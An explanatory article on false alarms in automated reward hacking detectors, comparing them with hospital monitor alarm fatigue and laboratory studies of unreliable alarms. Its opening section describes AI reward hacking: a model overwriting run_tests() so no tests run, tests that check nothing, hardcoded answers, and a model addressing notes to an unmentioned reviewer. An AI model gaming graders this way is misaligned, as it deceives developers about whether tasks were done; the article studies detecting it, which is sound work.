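# False Positives and the Adoption of Automated Reward Hacking Detectors

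## Reward hack detectors and the arithmetic of false alarms

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training or testing while defeating the purpose of the task. A reward hacking detector is any automated system that flags suspected cases. Developers want them because a model can make a hundred thousand attempts in a single training run, far more than people can read, and because cheating that earns a high score becomes more frequent as training continues.

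Reward hacking detectors also flag honest work. Each wrong flag does some harm, such as making the model slightly worse, halting a training run or taking up an engineer's afternoon, and people who see too many wrong flags may start ignoring all flags. AI companies have published little about how much this happens among their own staff. Hospitals and software companies have used error-prone automated warnings for decades, so much of what can be said about the adoption of reward hacking detectors is inferred from those fields.

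### How a model comes to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and each recorded attempt is called a rollout. An automatic grader gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This adjustment is called the update. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems in this way. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, and the algorithm compared every attempt with the others at the same problem. A solution that passed all the tests earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. Over 400 steps, the model made about 102,000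 attempts.

The experimenters left a loophole in the grading. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and if the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the grader's. One problem, for example, asks for the median of two sorted lists. The model can return any number and add a run_tests() that contains only a return statement. No tests run, so none fail, and the grader awards the full 3.5 points. Wong and colleagues also saw subtler hacks, such as tests that print values without checking them and tests that fit the model's own wrong answer. Nobody had prompted the model to do any of this. On the standard problem set, with no detector in place, hacks came to outnumber correct answers in every run.

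The same thing can happen wherever a score stands in for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation but which a model can raise by other means. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cases in eleven public datasets into six categories, from padding an answer to rewriting the code that computes the reward.

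Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends partly on how reward hacking is defined. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test but earns no reward because another test still fails. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) count flagging this as a correct detection, reasoning that training should discourage the attempt whether or not it works. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) consider code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones undesirable, but not reward hacking. Flagging such code is therefore a false positive under their definition, though it would be correct under a broader one.

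### What the detectors look at

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of detector. (AI papers often call detectors "monitors".) In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) logged a coding model's commands, network accesses, file edits and version-control operations and matched them against a list of suspicious patterns. One pattern was a search for the original pull request, the published change that contains the answer. Such rules are quick, and anyone can check what triggered them, but they don't account for why the model acted. Gabor and colleagues flagged every edit or deletion of the test files, including six cases in which Google's Gemini deleted the test script. All six solutions were correct, and Gemini had apparently learned in training to clean up after itself.

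To detect reward hacking with held-out tests, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. This check usually catches programs with memorised answers, but it also flags legitimate programs that miss an edge case or run too slowly. Each legitimate program it flagged had failed just one hidden test. The check also missed some shortcuts. Three times, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both sets of tests with a solution that did not work in general, because the problem's tests covered too few cases.

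A language model can also serve as the detector. It receives the task and the transcript, the full record of an agent's messages, actions and tool outputs in one attempt, and returns a suspicion score. Wong and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, and gave it a generic description of reward hacking that left out the run_tests() loophole. Such a judge can recognise tricks that nobody has written a rule for. Its quality depends heavily on the model. At one common threshold, the six judges that Quan and colleagues compared wrongly flagged anywhere from 2.2% to 35.3% of clean responses. Judges can also flag clean responses for weak reasons. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a legitimate solution as a shortcut because the code contained an adjustable parameter.

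A probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it writes, rather than its text. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 133,009 labelled attempts by the open model Qwen3-8B. One version scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) and averages the eight highest scores, so that a few suspicious lines stand out in a long answer. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Together with a check on simple features of the finished files, it added 8 milliseconds. The probe can also flag a suspected hack before the model has finished writing.

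The labels also matter. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a probe trained to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacks from those of a harmless control model. With this approach, even an honest answer from the hacking model is labeled a hack.

The four kinds of detector also provide different information for checking a flag. A rule comes with the command that matched it, and a held-out test comes with the input that failed. A judge can write out its reasons, which may be mistaken, and a probe gives only a score.

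Judges and probes return scores on a scale, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest work. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for their main probe so that it would flag 5% of the honest examples in a validation set.

### What a flag sets off, and who pays for a wrong one

The most direct response to a flag is to subtract points from the reward. In the standard set-up of Wong and colleagues, the penalty equalled the 3.0 points for a correct answer. An honest, correct solution that was flagged therefore ended up with 0.5, the same as a wrong program that merely compiled, and the update no longer favoured it. This harms the model's skill and, eventually, the people who use the model. Because no person handles the flag, nobody notices the mistake. The harm from these errors depends on their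 pattern as well as their number.

Developers can instead drop the flagged rollout from the update. If the attempt was honest, the model learns nothing from it and the computing time is wasted, but the model does not learn to avoid good work. The loss is worst when the dropped attempt was the only correct one among the sixteen at that problem. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something in between. The method adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Ordinary rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only one, which the developers delete after training. In the basic method, the flag does not change the reward. A wrong flag still causes a loss, because the developers delete what the model learned from the honest rollout.

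A flag may also point to a fault in the task. If many rollouts overwrite run_tests(), the obvious remedy is to repair the grader. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to its training environments (the tasks, their graders and supporting software) for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. When such a flag is wrong, the environment's owner looks for a fault that does not exist, and training goes without a good task in the meantime.

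Stopping or rewinding a run is far more disruptive. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. If Anthropic had misread the notes, it would have thrown away three days of frontier training for no reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a strict rule for alarms about security breaches, rather than reward hacking alone. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. Any false alarm they can't rule out in time therefore delays research.

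Many flags first go to a person for triage, which means checking which flags are real and deciding what to do about them. This takes up reviewers' time. Gabor and colleagues had only 27 problems to review by hand, so this was manageable. Anthropic also had people adjudicate its flagged environments, but by spring 2026 hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the model kept training on flawed environments for longer than it should have.

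### Why most flags can be wrong

Four quantities describe how a detector performs on a given set of rollouts:

- The true positive rate is the share of real hacks that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that really are hacks.
- The false alarm share is the share of all flags that are wrong.

The false positive rate and the false alarm share have the same numerator, the number of wrong flags. They differ in what they divide it by: all the honest cases for the rate, all the flags for the share. Bayes' theorem connects them. Write T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Then

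false alarm share = F × (1 − b) / (F × (1 − b) + T × b)

The numerator is the fraction of all rollouts that are honest and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction that are flagged hacks.

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 rollouts, roughly the number in one coding run in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. It has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of the rollouts are hacks, it flags 900 of the 1,000 hacks and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest rollouts, so about 85% of its 5,850 flags are wrong. If 20% are hacks, it flags 18,000 of the 20,000 hacks and 4,000 of the 80,000 honest rollouts, and only about 18% of its flags are wrong.

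| Base rate | Real hacks | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 18% |

Catching more hacks would hardly help in the 1% case, because 83% of the flags would still be wrong even if the detector caught every hack. The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.9% before half the flags are right, and to about 0.1% before nine in ten are.

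Both ends of the table are realistic. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when the prompt did not invite them. The Qwen Team's automated review of its training rollouts found seven kinds of suspect behaviour, each in about 4% to 30% of rollouts, though not every instance was a successful hack. Rates can be higher still in tests of finished models. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions on a coding benchmark.

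The base rate can also change during a single training run. The model in the run_tests() experiment did not hack before training, but by the end of training without a detector, it hacked more often than it answered correctly. If a detector's true and false positive rates stayed constant, its flags would be least reliable at the start of training, when fixing the grader would help most.

For the same reason, the share of rollouts flagged is a poor estimate of the base rate. In the 1% example, the detector flags 5.85% of rollouts, so a developer who treated every flag as a real hack would overstate the amount of hacking almost sixfold.

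The best measure of a detector's false alarms depends on how its flags are used. If a person checks each flag, the share of flags that are false matters more, and at a base rate of 1% the reviewer has to open between six and seven flags for each real hack. If a flag triggers an automatic penalty, the false positive rate better indicates the damage, since 5% of honest rollouts lose their reward however common hacks are. A detector could therefore be accurate enough for automatic penalties even if it raises far too many false alarms for human review.

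Comparisons with other fields need care because studies of hospital alarms and of bug-finding software usually report the share of alarms that are false, and many of them call it the "false positive rate". If 85% of a hospital monitor's alarms are false and a reward hack detector has a false positive rate of 5%, the two could still be equally accurate. Converting one figure into the other requires the base rate and the true positive rate, and for a heart monitor that runs all day, it isn't clear how to count the times it was correctly silent. *The Verification Horizon* uses "false positive" to mean a wrong solution that passes the tests, so in that paper a successful reward hack is itself a false positive of the grader.

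The other fields also count some correct warnings as failures. Hospital researchers call an alarm non-actionable if it requires no response, and software engineers call a warning an effective false positive if the developer takes no positive action on it. Both terms apply whether or not the warning is correct. A detector benchmark that scores flags only against true labels would count some such warnings as successes.

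## Hospital monitor alarms and the staff who stop answering them

False alarms in hospitals affect how staff use monitors more than whether hospitals buy them. Nurses in intensive care rarely choose whether a patient has a heart monitor, but they decide how quickly to respond to its alarms, and they can often change its limits, turn down its volume or silence it. Researchers have counted the alarms, checked them against recordings and filmed nurses responding to them.

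### How a monitor raises an alarm

A physiologic monitor is a bedside device that continuously measures heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, blood oxygen and other signs. Electrodes on the skin pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG). The monitor raises a parameter alarm if a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, an arrhythmia alarm if its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and a technical alarm if, for instance, an electrode comes loose. Depending on the settings, an alarm may beep until someone silences it, beep briefly or appear only as text on the screen.

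Manufacturers supply default alarm limits, hospitals often change them, and staff can adjust them further for each patient. The defaults tend to favour false alarms over misses because a missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient in minutes, while a false alarm means a nurse walks to the bedside unnecessarily.

Some false alarms come from the way monitors recognise a heartbeat. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, explain that each normal beat produces a large spike on the ECG. If the heart's main pumping chambers stop, small waves from the upper chambers can continue, and a monitor that counted these as beats would not sound an alarm. A US standard therefore requires monitors to ignore spikes smaller than 0.15 millivolts. Manufacturers choose a higher cut-off, such as 0.5 millivolts, so monitors can miss real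 but weak beats and sound the alarm for a stopped heart.

Some alarms also remain in use after the medical reason for them has gone. Monitors still flag premature ventricular contractions, a type of extra heartbeat. In the late 1960s, doctors believed these beats led to fatal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs, but a trial published in 1989 found more deaths with the drugs than with a placebo.

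The argument for cautious defaults rests on judging each alarm separately, so it omits how staff respond to a real alarm after a hundred false ones.

### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

In March 2013, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for all 461 patients treated in the five adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 48,173 hours of monitoring, the monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, including 854,901 for premature ventricular contractions. Most appeared only as text, because the hospital reserves sound for alarms it considers clinically important, but 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

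Four nurse scientists examined all 12,671 alarms of six audible arrhythmia types to find out how many were correct. They could see seven ECG traces, while the bedside screen showed only two, and they checked blood pressure and oxygen readings when available. For example, they classed an alarm for a stopped heart as false if any trace showed a heartbeat. When pairs of annotators rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

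The annotators judged 11,251 of the alarms, or 88.8%, to be false. The share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart pumping, 67% for a stopped heart, and 97% for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. Because the annotators examined only alarms, their work does not show how many emergencies the monitors missed.

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeats were weak in most of the traces, so the monitor repeatedly failed to count them. Even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were too, so the overall result does not depend on this patient.

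The annotators rated signal quality as poor in only 9% of the false alarms. More often, the software did not use all the traces. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one trace showed a visible heartbeat. Brief movements could also imitate a dangerous rhythm. In one recording, probably made while the patient was brushing their teeth, six traces seemed to show ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat.

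Staff had also left many settings unadjusted. One patient had a long-lasting irregular heart rhythm and an average rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Patients with pacemakers need a mode that helps the monitor recognise the pacemaker's signals, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them.

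Many true alarms required no treatment. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were true, and 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Among the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who assumed that any given tachycardia alarm needed no treatment would almost always have been right, but would have been wrong about those 12.

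### How long nurses take to respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many alarms that call for no action. Using up to six cameras in each room, they filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to an intervention or a bedside consultation. By this definition, 12.9% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward were actionable. Many of the rest were still accurate; in intensive care, 75.6% of clinical alarms correctly described the patient's condition.

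The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured the time until the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window. For most clinical alarms, the nurse's phone showed only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse could not tell from the message whether the alarm was minor or the patient's heart had stopped. The table groups 647 such alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

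| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Modelled response (minutes) | Half answered within (minutes) | Three-quarters answered within (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
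| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response time roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care between the lowest and highest groups. On the ward, the delay came mostly from a minority of alarms. Nurses there answered half the alarms in the highest group within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the lowest group, but they took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them.

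Bonafide and colleagues called the work exploratory, and these results do not establish that the earlier alarms caused the delay. The sample was too small to adjust for how many patients each nurse had or how ill they were, and a busy shift could produce both more alarms and slower responses. When possible, the researchers also approached nurses whose patients had unusually high alarm rates before approaching others.

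The team's larger follow-up study, which accounted for more of these factors, did not reproduce the result. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on one unit. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. Response time was affected by several other circumstances, but not by the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

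| Circumstance | Response (minutes) | Comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 for more than two patients |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 with a year or more |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | 11.1 for other patients |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 if they had not |
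| No family in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summary *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. The average is encouraging, but it is based on at most 50 actionable alarms and cannot rule out an occasional dangerous delay.

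Recent alarms may have shown no effect because experienced nurses already expect the next alarm to be unimportant. When only one alarm in 235 is actionable, another two hours of alarms barely changes what a nurse has come to expect after a year on the unit. The faster responses of new nurses fit this explanation, although new nurses may also just be more cautious.

The effect of alarm load also appears small in emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half the low-severity alarms within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms per hour added one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms, while an extra 4.8 per hour added one second for low-severity alarms. These times measure how quickly staff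 confirmed an alarm, not how quickly they examined the patient, so they are not directly comparable with those from Philadelphia.

In a simulator, researchers can change the alarms while keeping the patients the same. For *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues asked 30 nurses and nursing assistants to look after three mannequins, one of them on a monitor, while phoning the pharmacy and doing other routine tasks. The monitor's default settings produced 18 alarms, eight of them actionable. Settings adjusted to the patient produced the same eight and three others. Participants addressed 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the adjusted ones. With the adjusted settings, they also made fewer errors and rated their workload lower, at 52.4 instead of 57.6 on a standard index. Those who reported a higher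 workload tended to address a smaller share of the alarms.

These percentages have different denominators, so they are weaker evidence than they look that extra alarms crowd out important ones. Participants addressed about 12 of the 18 alarms under the default settings and between nine and ten of the 11 under the adjusted settings. They may have answered every actionable alarm in both conditions and skipped some of the unimportant ones. The fall in errors is better evidence that fewer alarms helped.

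Some staff go beyond responding slowly and turn alarms off. Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues surveyed all 39 nurses in a Texas cardiac and transplant unit for *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (2015). All but one agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately. In a 2011 survey of 4,278 hospital workers across the United States, 78% agreed. This can happen soon after a hospital introduces monitors. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) describes a children's unit where nurses welcomed the alarms for detecting deterioration early. After false alarms, they began to ignore the monitors, set the limits to extreme values or switch the sound off.

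### Deaths linked to unanswered alarms

In 2010, a patient at a prestigious US medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the death.

Shanmugham and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related patient deaths. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) separately reports 98 adverse events in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff reacted to an alarm wrongly or too late, and 80 of the patients died. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a safety alert in 2013 and named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related incidents. It then adopted a national safety goal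 that required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014, with further requirements due in 2016.

These records show that patients have died after staff failed to act on alarms, but they are much weaker evidence that false alarms were the reason. An alarm may go unanswered because the nurse is with another patient, the volume is too low or someone has set an unsafe alarm limit, and investigators have to judge the cause afterwards. Counts of reported deaths also omit unreported cases and emergencies in which staff responded in time, and they can't show how many patients would have lived if there had been fewer false alarms. In 2015, after the alert and the safety goal, Bonafide and colleagues still noted how little empirical evidence there was for alarm fatigue in hospitals.

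### What happens when hospitals reduce alarms

Changing the default settings can eliminate many alarms at once. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a project in the Texas unit where the 39 nurses worked. The hospital changed 17 settings and retrained the nurses. Some alarms duplicated others. The hospital turned off the atrial fibrillation alarm, for example, because the irregular heart rate alarm already covered it. It also averaged oxygen readings over ten seconds so that a momentary dip would no longer trigger an alarm.

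Over ten weeks, alarms fell from 87.86 to 59.18 per patient per day, but the nurses' opinions hardly changed. Of the 24 who completed surveys before and after, at most six changed their answer to any one question, and the researchers had decided in advance not to treat fewer than eight changes as meaningful. Nurses still complained that alarms were frequent and monitors were hard to use.

This may be because nearly all of the reduction came from eight types of heart-rhythm alarm that the hospital had switched off. Blood pressure alarms, the most common type, fell only from 38.05 to 33.67 per patient per day, and oxygen alarms rose slightly despite the averaging. The nurses heard fewer alarms, but those that remained were probably not much more reliable. The project also had no comparison unit, and it began less than three months after the staff had moved to a new building with new monitors.

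Lewandowska and colleagues describe a US hospital that had more success. It followed a nursing association's recommendations, which include replacing ECG electrodes daily, preparing the skin properly and monitoring only patients who need it. Alarms fell by 30%, and 12% fewer staff thought that nuisance alarms were too frequent. Because the hospital introduced several measures together, it is unclear how much the daily electrode changes contributed. They may have contributed little, since Drew and colleagues found that poor signals accounted for few of the false alarms at UCSF.

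A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many alarms, because many measurements return to normal by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that lengthening the delay for oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of them, but that estimate came from replaying old recordings, without data on patient outcomes. A delay can also be too long. At UCSF, requiring ventricular tachycardia to last ten seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms for it, most of which needed no treatment. Waiting 30 seconds would have delayed the alarm in all 12 life-threatening cases.

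Wider limits involve the same trade-off. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of recent projects, includes one in which hospital staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, with no reported loss of safety. But emergencies are rare, so a small study would probably not detect a modest increase in missed ones.

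Adjusting each patient's limits should work better than any single default, but it takes time and skill from nurses who already have too many alarms. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to perform 40 common tasks on the monitors their hospital used. Only half could deal with a false ECG alarm, and only nine could check which blood pressure reading had triggered an alarm and change it if necessary. When staff leave the defaults in place, poor device design may therefore be as much to blame as carelessness.

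Training can help somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how nurses responded to alarms before and after receiving a manual on handling them. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and either dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. For more than half the alarms, nurses still responded late, did not respond or just pressed the silence button.

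Software could also filter the alarms. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, list neural networks, random forests and other machine-learning methods that researchers have investigated for this purpose. Their own, simpler algorithm estimates the probability that an alarm is false from the state of the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes and whether the patient has moved around or changed position in bed. Nurses still receive the alarm, with the estimate attached, so the software never discards a real emergency. But a nurse might ignore a real alarm if its estimated probability of being false is high. Fernandes and colleagues also tested the method only in a simulation with four patients.

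The evidence for these programmes remains mixed. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications, eight of which reported original work. The benefits varied between studies, and the evidence did not establish that combining several measures worked better than using one. The review found little direct evidence on whether improvements lasted or whether staff became better at noticing patients in danger. National surveys show no sign of a general improvement after the Joint Commission's goal. According to Lewandowska and colleagues, the share of respondents who thought nuisance alarms were too frequent was 81% in 2006, 76% in 2011 and 87% in 2016.

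### What alarm fatigue might be

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a literature review by Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), found no agreed definition of "alarm fatigue". Drew and colleagues use the term for a loss of sensitivity after many alarms, while Fernandes and colleagues use it for the lack of response itself. Under the second definition, it is circular to say that alarm fatigue causes staff not to respond.

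If the problem is desensitisation, nurses stop noticing the sound, much as people stop hearing a ticking clock. They should then respond more slowly to every alarm that sounds the same, including the important ones. The 2010 death fits this explanation because none of the staff remembered the alarms. The Philadelphia hospital's finding that responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift also fits, although ordinary tiredness would have the same effect.

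Another possible explanation is workload, since a nurse may believe an alarm but be unable to leave another patient. Response times support this, at 3.5 minutes for nurses with one patient and 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. If workload is the cause, even perfectly accurate alarms would go unanswered if there were too many.

Nurses may also be giving less weight to unreliable alarms, which can be a reasonable use of limited time. If one alarm in 235 is actionable and each check takes a minute, a nurse who checks them all would need almost four hours per actionable alarm. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses instead judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. This explains why nurses responded much faster to lethal arrhythmia alarms and to patients who had needed help before. It may also explain why they responded more slowly when family were present,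 since a relative could call for help. In Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, 15 nurses interviewed in Taiwan describe similar judgements. They set wider alarm limits for stable patients and sometimes ignored an alarm that rang too often, but everyone rushed to a red alarm.

Desensitisation alone does not easily explain the selective responses in Philadelphia and Sweden. Discounting and workload together explain more of the evidence, and people in laboratory experiments also respond less to unreliable alarms. But discounting that is reasonable on average can still lead to a patient's death, because nurses cannot always tell from an alarm whether the patient is in danger.

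The explanations also suggest different remedies. Fewer sounds would address desensitisation, while more staff or fewer interruptions would address workload. If nurses are discounting unreliable alarms, reducing the number will do little unless a larger share of the remaining alarms deserve a response. The Texas project is consistent with this, since it removed a third of the alarms per patient and barely changed what nurses thought of the rest. However, it measured nurses' opinions, not how quickly they responded.

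## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Hospital wards with many false alarms are often busy too, so it is hard to tell whether a nurse who ignores an alarm distrusts it or has no time for it. In a laboratory, researchers can control both how many alarms are false and how busy people are. But most participants in these experiments are students, for whom a mistake has no serious consequences, so the results are better evidence about why people ignore alarms than about how often professionals ignore them.

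### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after experiencing false ones. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied it by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Three successive warnings came before the shock, and people had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz looked for effects of false alarms on both fear and protective behaviour. Someone may be less frightened by a second warning and still take precautions, so Breznitz tried to separate the two effects by varying how long people had to decide.

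Later experiments used tasks closer to an operator's job. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that required quick, coordinated movements. Cockpit alarms interrupted them, and either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

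Probability matching usually leads to more mistakes than the all-or-none strategy of always choosing the response that is more often right. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 25% is right 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted response, matching can be safer than ignoring every alarm, but answering every alarm may be better still. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even with money at stake, although many of them rate the all-or-none strategy as better once someone describes it.

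Matching was less common in a later experiment. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of containers that were bad, from about 5% to about 82%. Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the system's actual record.

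Only 21 of the 56 students used a mixed strategy. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Students who used a mixed strategy tended to answer more often than matching would predict. When 10% of alarms were true, for example, they answered 20%.

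Response times may also change abruptly at some level of reliability. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded as the share of true warnings varied. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slow when only 25% were.

### Compliance, reliance and the harm from each kind of error

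People also respond to an alarm system when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none. An engineer who leaves a detector's flagged transcripts unopened is not complying with it, while one who reads the unflagged transcripts as well, in case the detector missed something, is not relying on it.

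In Meyer's original account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two effects are separate in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button if the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. Two of the aids were right in only 60% of trials. One gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other had 32 misses and no false alarms. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

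| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Detection score | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

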